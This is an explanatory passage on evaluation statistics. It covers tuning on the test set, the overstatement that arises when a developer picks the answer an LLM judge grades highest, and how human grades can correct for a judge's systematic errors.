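Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. They trained each model with 30 random settings and picked the best setting twice, once on a separate validation set and once on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on five tasks, training 36,000 models in total.

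| Task | Average gain in test accuracy from tuning on the test set | Runs in which both choices scored the same |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 1.13 points | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1.28 points | 13% |

The order of the models hardly changed. The effect is small mainly because the same setting is often best on both sets, in which case tuning on the test set gains nothing. With 30 settings and 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of 1.3 points, about ten times the gain on CIFAR-10. Models trained on the same data also tend to make the same mistakes, and shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse, as in Smith and Winkler's oil field example.

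Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless and that researchers should openly report it. That seems reasonable when tuning means trying a few dozen random settings and every model in the comparison is tuned the same way. The conclusion does not apply to a search that learns from each result, which they did not test. A program that rewrites a prompt thousands of times in response to its held-out score is much more like the analyst with 10,000 variables.

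### Errors that every grade repeats

Fresh grades remove the effect of the judge's noise on the estimate, but not the judge's systematic errors. Write grade $k$ of answer $a$ as

$$R_{a,k} = q_a + b_a + \varepsilon_{a,k},$$

where $q_a$ is the answer's real quality, $b_a$ is an error that the judge repeats every time, and $\varepsilon_{a,k}$ is noise. A fresh grade for the winner $W$ averages $\mathbb{E}[q_W] + \mathbb{E}[b_W]$. The second term tends to be positive, because the choice favours answers that the judge overrates.

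Suppose four answers all have a quality of 6, and the repeated error and the noise in a single grade are both normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Grades per answer | Winner's average, reused | Fresh grade for the winner | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.46 | 6.73 | 6 |
| 4 | 7.15 | 6.92 | 6 |
| 16 | 7.06 | 7.00 | 6 |
| Unlimited | 7.03 | 7.03 | 6 |

With more grades, the reused average and the fresh grade converge on the same wrong number. The fresh grade even becomes less accurate, because less noise makes the developer more likely to pick the answer the judge overrates most.

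Shah and Li simulated this by giving all the grades of an answer a shared error, with true means ranging from 0 to 1. Holdout Best-of-N overstated the chosen answer's true mean by 0.06 when the shared error made up 10% of a grade's variance, by 0.18 at 40%, and by 0.31 at 80%.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a real judge, GPT-5, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, and GPT-5 graded every answer once from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these grades with reference scores supplied with the data, which are also only a proxy for quality.

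The correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But choosing the highest-graded of the four answers achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. This method picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

The correlation is misleading because it combines the judge's ability to recognise prompts that every chatbot answers poorly with its ability to choose among answers to one prompt. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help with that choice. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Adding an obviously bad answer for each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at choosing among the original four.

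The judge ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's output, so grading the winner again would have given nearly the same score. Holdout Best-of-N would have correctly measured very little overstatement of the judge's own mean, even though the choices were barely better than random.

Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different grades, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. If the judge's grading were more random, averaging several grades might separate some of those answers, but Landesberg did not test this. Rescaling the grades to match the reference scores hardly changed the quality of the choices, because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order.

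Asking the judge which of two answers is better helped more. On 7,000 pairs, some of them easy, direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible improvement, while separate grades achieved 21%. The judge could evidently tell many tied answers apart. But when Landesberg fixed the budget and had the judge compare all pairs among four answers, comparison did worse than grading.

Other judges did better or worse on a sample of 500 prompts:

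| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A better judge is worth having, but adding a second one may help little because it can repeat the first one's errors, as a second model did with the refugee placements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with classifier-like judges on data that people had also graded. On graded scales, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with the people. Passing the first judge's uncertain verdicts to a second judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

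A developer can measure the judge's systematic error by asking people to grade some of the winners. Suppose the judge's fresh grades for the winners average 6.9 over 5,000 prompts, and people grade the winners for 200 of these prompts, chosen at random. If the people's grades average 6.1 and the judge's grades for the same 200 winners average 7.0, the judge overrates winners by about 0.9, and the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 6.0. If the differences between the judge's grades and the people's have a standard deviation of 1.5, the correction has a standard error of about 0.1. The people must grade winners rather than ordinary answers, because the judge's average error on ordinary answers may be close to zero.
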